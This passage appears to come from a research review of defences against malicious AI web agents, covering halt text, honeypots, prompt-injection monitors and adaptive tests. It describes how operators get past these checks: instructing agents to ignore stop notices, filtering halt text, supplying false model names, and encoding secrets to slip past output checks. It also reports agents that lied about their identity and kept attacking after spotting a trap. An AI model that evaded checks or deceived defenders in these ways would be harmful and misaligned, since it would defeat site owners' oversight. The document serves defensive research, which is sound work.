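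Some of the remaining halts may have had little to do with AutoGuard's text. When AutoGuard stopped the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent, the model's reasoning cited the text as the reason in 90% of cases, but that share fell to 20% for the prepared agent. The optimised string works as a rough placebo because models almost never cited it, yet 7.4% of the prepared GPT-5.2 agent's runs halted after reaching it. AutoGuard's effect on this agent may therefore be closer to 11 percentage points than 18.5.

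The extra instruction had a small drawback for the operator: GPT-5.2 refused about 31% of the harmful tasks at the start with the instruction and about 25% without it. This may be because an order to ignore safety notices is itself suspicious. But with AutoGuard's text on the page, the instruction still raised the share of all GPT-5.2 runs that never halted from 12% to 51%.

KILLBENCH's fixed list of jailbreaks also understates how much the operator's choice of attack can matter. The average halting rate varied only between 26.4% and 33.9% across the ten types on the list, but a single instruction of a kind missing from it reduced AutoGuard's rate by more than two-thirds.

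This is still a mild form of adaptation, because the agent's instruction was fixed, whereas a real operator could rewrite it after every halt. In KILLBENCH, the halt text also always reaches the agent. If an operator combined the instruction with a filter that blocked the text for nine agents in ten, AutoGuard would succeed only about 1.6% of the time overall.

### Looking out for decoys

Decoys rely on the attacker mistaking them for something real, but an operator can also warn an agent about them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), as reported by Pasquini and colleagues, tested an agent that probes computer networks for weaknesses. The agent correctly identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues that give them away, compared with 19% without the clues.

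The agent attacked network services, so the result only partly applies to web agents. Attackers can study the code of open-source honeypots for quirks that give them away. An invented lecturer in a staff directory has no public code to study, although an agent might notice that the person has no publications or appears nowhere else on the university's site.

A recognition rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because an agent that treated every machine as a honeypot would recognise every honeypot but attack nothing. In another study that Pasquini and colleagues cite, attack agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots. If such an agent often mistakes real systems for honeypots, it will leave them alone, and a defender might encourage this by giving real systems a few signs of a honeypot.

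Decoys that contain instructions are easier to recognise. When Pasquini and colleagues used a prompt injection to ask attacking agents for their model's name, every agent identified the injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs they analysed, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection. The agents told their operators and continued the attack. A version that asked for the same information as an ordinary part of connecting to the server aroused no suspicion during the attack.

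Defenders can adapt too. Pasquini and colleagues use an automated process to improve their traps. Agents attack a draft and then answer questions about whether it seemed real, and another model uses the answers to revise it. The researchers expect any deception to lose its effect as it becomes public, so they treat revision as ongoing.

Defenders should also test each repair against the attacker's next move, as one of the researchers' own repairs shows. When operators told their agents to give a false model name, the accuracy of the combined method, which accepts any plausible name, fell to 8%. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a name only if they had writing samples from that model, and accuracy recovered to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. An operator who chose the name of a sampled model would get past the new rule.

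### Protecting honest agents disables halt text

Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages because those commands can hijack legitimate agents. As that training improves, text placed in a page to halt malicious agents works less well.

Software engineers stopped SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by fixing the structure of each command before inserting any data, so they no longer had to detect malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for language models because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

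Developers could try to train models to ignore every instruction in a page except a request to stop, since stopping seems safer than sending data or making a payment. But anyone who can post a comment could exploit this exception. The abuse would mostly harm honest users, because a hostile operator can choose a model without the exception.

Halt text might survive the training if it gave the model facts and let it decide whether to stop. For example, a notice that staff have not agreed to the collection of their addresses contains no command for the model to ignore. KILLBENCH's legal notice comes closest to this approach, and it halted only 6.9% of the runs in which the operator had prepared the agent. But that notice also includes a direct order to stop, so purely factual text remains untested.

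Current models have not learned to ignore pages completely. In the injection test by Pasquini and colleagues, agents sent 27 replies over 30 runs, but the replies were empty or contained a false name. These agents partly followed an instruction they had identified as hostile. Partial obedience would not be enough for halt text, since an agent that acknowledges a notice but continues copying has not stopped.

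### A signed channel between the site and the agent

Lee and colleagues describe halt text as a stopgap because the web lacks an authenticated channel for sites to tell agents what they may do. With such a channel, the university could publish a rule that automated visitors may read individual profiles but not copy the directory, and sign it with a cryptographic key that only it holds. The agent's harness would check the signature, then either enforce the rule itself or pass it to the model as a message from the site.

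This would resolve the conflict for honest agents. Legitimate restrictions would arrive separately, so the model could ignore every instruction in the page's ordinary text. Someone who posted a comment could not forge a restriction without the university's key. If a planted comment told a student's agent to copy the directory, the harness would already have the university's rule against copying it.

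A hostile operator has no reason to honour the rule. The harness that checks the signature is the operator's own software, so the operator can delete the check or discard the message. The signature proves who wrote the rule, but it does not give the university control over the machine that receives it. A model provider could enforce the rule only if the harness passed it on.

The university could instead close the directory to automated visitors unless they presented a credential from an operator it trusted. Its own server would enforce the restriction regardless of the model's output. Lee and colleagues list credentialed access among the methods that KILLBENCH does not measure. An operator could still have the agent pose as a human visitor, so the university would have to detect agents reliably or require everyone to log in. A login would deter copying but also make it harder for students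 to look up office hours.

### Monitors that attackers have studied

The main studies of adaptive attacks on monitors and similar checks used chat models and tool-using agents. Like web agents, tool-using agents act on outside systems and read text from strangers, but they usually call named functions with labelled inputs, whereas a web agent may click an unlabelled button. The most directly relevant results on web agents are narrower. Zhou and colleagues kept a web agent's monitor busy until it timed out, and Lee, Chang and colleagues exploited a gap in the timing of their own check.

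In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences that operate on or inside the model. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompts that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instruction after it | Above 95% |
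| Classifiers that screen text for injections | Above 90% |
| A model trained to resist injections | 96% |

Human attackers reached a 100% success rate. These results are a reason to discount the reported accuracy of any monitor tested only against known attacks, such as ShieldAgent, which scored 90–92% on recordings of two attack methods. They don't show that an adaptive attacker would defeat ShieldAgent at the same rate, because nobody in the study attacked it.

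Narisetty and colleagues also describe Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On another set it missed 69% of attacks, and it missed all of them after an attacker made a trivial change.

### Nine ways to guard a secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defences last. A chat model was given a system message containing three secrets, such as an access token, and an attacking model tried to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies after each round. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

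The researchers compared nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. The table leaves out two, one with no defence and one that combined everything except the output check.

| Defence | First near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input check using fixed patterns and a second model | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the system message | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Round 247 |
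| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| Output check in ordinary code | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |

The input check, which resembles many monitors for web agents, failed first. It had to recognize an attack however it was phrased, while the output check only had to compare the reply with known text.

After 25 rounds, none of these defences had suffered a near-complete leak. One defence held until round 277. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a severity scale from 0 to 1, and its worst by the end scored 0.95. Leaks usually stayed small for a long time and then became serious in a single round, so a short test gives little warning. Deep and colleagues say that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk greatly overestimating a defence. By their figures, even 100 rounds would not have exposed two of the five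 defences that failed.

Combining weak defences still had some value. When the researchers used every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no leak scored above 0.10.

The output check had a perfect record, but information could still have escaped. The check blocked any reply containing exact text from the system message, and the test counted a leak only when such text got through. A reply that encoded or paraphrased a secret could have passed the check without being counted as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows only that the attacker could not stop the code from blocking exact text. The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

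The number of attacks is also unclear. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks over six long runs, but six runs at its stated 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

A university running its own web agent could use the same principle against hijacking. Its harness could compare every outgoing message with the 2,000 addresses in the directory and end the run if several appeared. Injected text could not override this check, but it could get the agent to evade it by encoding the addresses first. For payments, the finance office could check the recipient's account number against an approved list. Account numbers are harder to disguise because the bank needs the real number. No comparable list exists for divisive comments, which an agent can word in many different ways.

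### Attacking a check on actions

Some defences put a fixed policy between the model and its tools, so that only permitted actions go ahead, whatever the model outputs. Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec is one example. Another is Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may use. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, Progent cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0%.

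Narisetty and colleagues warn that most evidence for such systems comes from the kind of fixed list of attacks that had made earlier defences look strong. In June 2026, they proposed a protocol for testing these systems against attackers who know the defence. They call for independent tests across several systems and models, with and without access to the model's internals. Attackers here have to get the agent to do something harmful that the policy allows, rather than slip text past a detector.

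For the protocol's first run, the researchers attacked Progent on AgentDojo. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

| Condition | Average attack success over three runs |
|---|---|
| Known attacks, no defence | 25.8% |
| Known attacks, Progent | 4.2% |
| One hand-written adaptive attack, Progent | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent only 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the known attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can always go back to a known attack, so a strong adaptive test should find a success rate at least as high. The 2.6% therefore reflects that particular attack more than the limits of Progent, and 4.2% is the better estimate of what this attacker could achieve. Narisetty and colleagues describe the run as a single small-scale result and leave attacks that exploit the model's internals for future work.

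Even if injected text can't override a fixed policy, the policy can still fail when its information about what to trust is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that most designs trust whatever the user enters, so an attacker can succeed by getting the user to paste in hostile text. An approved list of payees fails in the same way if a hijacked agent can edit it.

The result probably carries over best to web agents that use prepared functions, such as Baya with its catalogue or an agent using tools that a site offers through WebMCP. The policy can then use the function call to identify a payment and its recipient. If an agent works by clicking, the policy has to infer both from the page, which the attacker may have written.

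### What a sound test would report

1. What the attacker knows. KILLBENCH's prepared agent expects a stop signal, and the filtering attacker in Lee and colleagues' earlier test expects halt text. Narisetty and colleagues assume full knowledge of the defence's design. In the test by Deep and colleagues, the attacker starts without the secrets and learns about the defence from its replies.

2. What the attacker may change. All of the studies indicate this, but each allows only part of what a real attacker could do. No test of halt text here combines a filter, a prepared agent and a modified model, although a hostile operator could use all three.

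3. How much the attacker may spend. Deep and colleagues are the clearest, with the number of attempts and the round in which each defence failed. The filtering test adds the attacker's delay and cost per page. The Claude figures show how success grows with the number of attempts.

4. How often the signal reaches the model. KILLBENCH deliberately holds this constant, so its halting rates are upper limits. The filtering test captures the effect of losing the signal, but only as part of overall attack success.

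5. How often the agent stops after receiving the signal. KILLBENCH supplies this and separates it from refusals at the start. It also checks that the agent doesn't resume after a retry.

6. How much harm the agent does first. KILLBENCH distinguishes an immediate halt from one after partial execution, but it does not measure whether the harmful task succeeded. Deep and colleagues do score the severity of each leak. For the directory, the useful figure would be the number of profiles copied before the halt.

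7. How many legitimate runs the same defence stops. KILLBENCH supplies this for the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent. Deep and colleagues do not report how many harmless replies their output check would block. *Rouxii*'s counterpart would be the share of real systems that the prepared agent avoids.

8. Whether the result holds across models, harnesses and repeated runs. KILLBENCH covers several models and types of agent, but with one run per condition. Narisetty and colleagues average three runs on one model. Deep and colleagues repeated the long test three times for each of the two defences that held.

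9. How the test decides that an attack failed. In KILLBENCH, a language model judges whether each step is a refusal, and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 steps (Cohen's κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The leak test needs a judge that doesn't share the output check's blind spot for encoded text.

10. What happens after each side responds. Lee and colleagues tested a counter-measure to the filter, and Pasquini and colleagues repaired their method after agents lied to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives the attacker the last move, which is also the position of a hostile operator who can read the university's page before sending the next agent.
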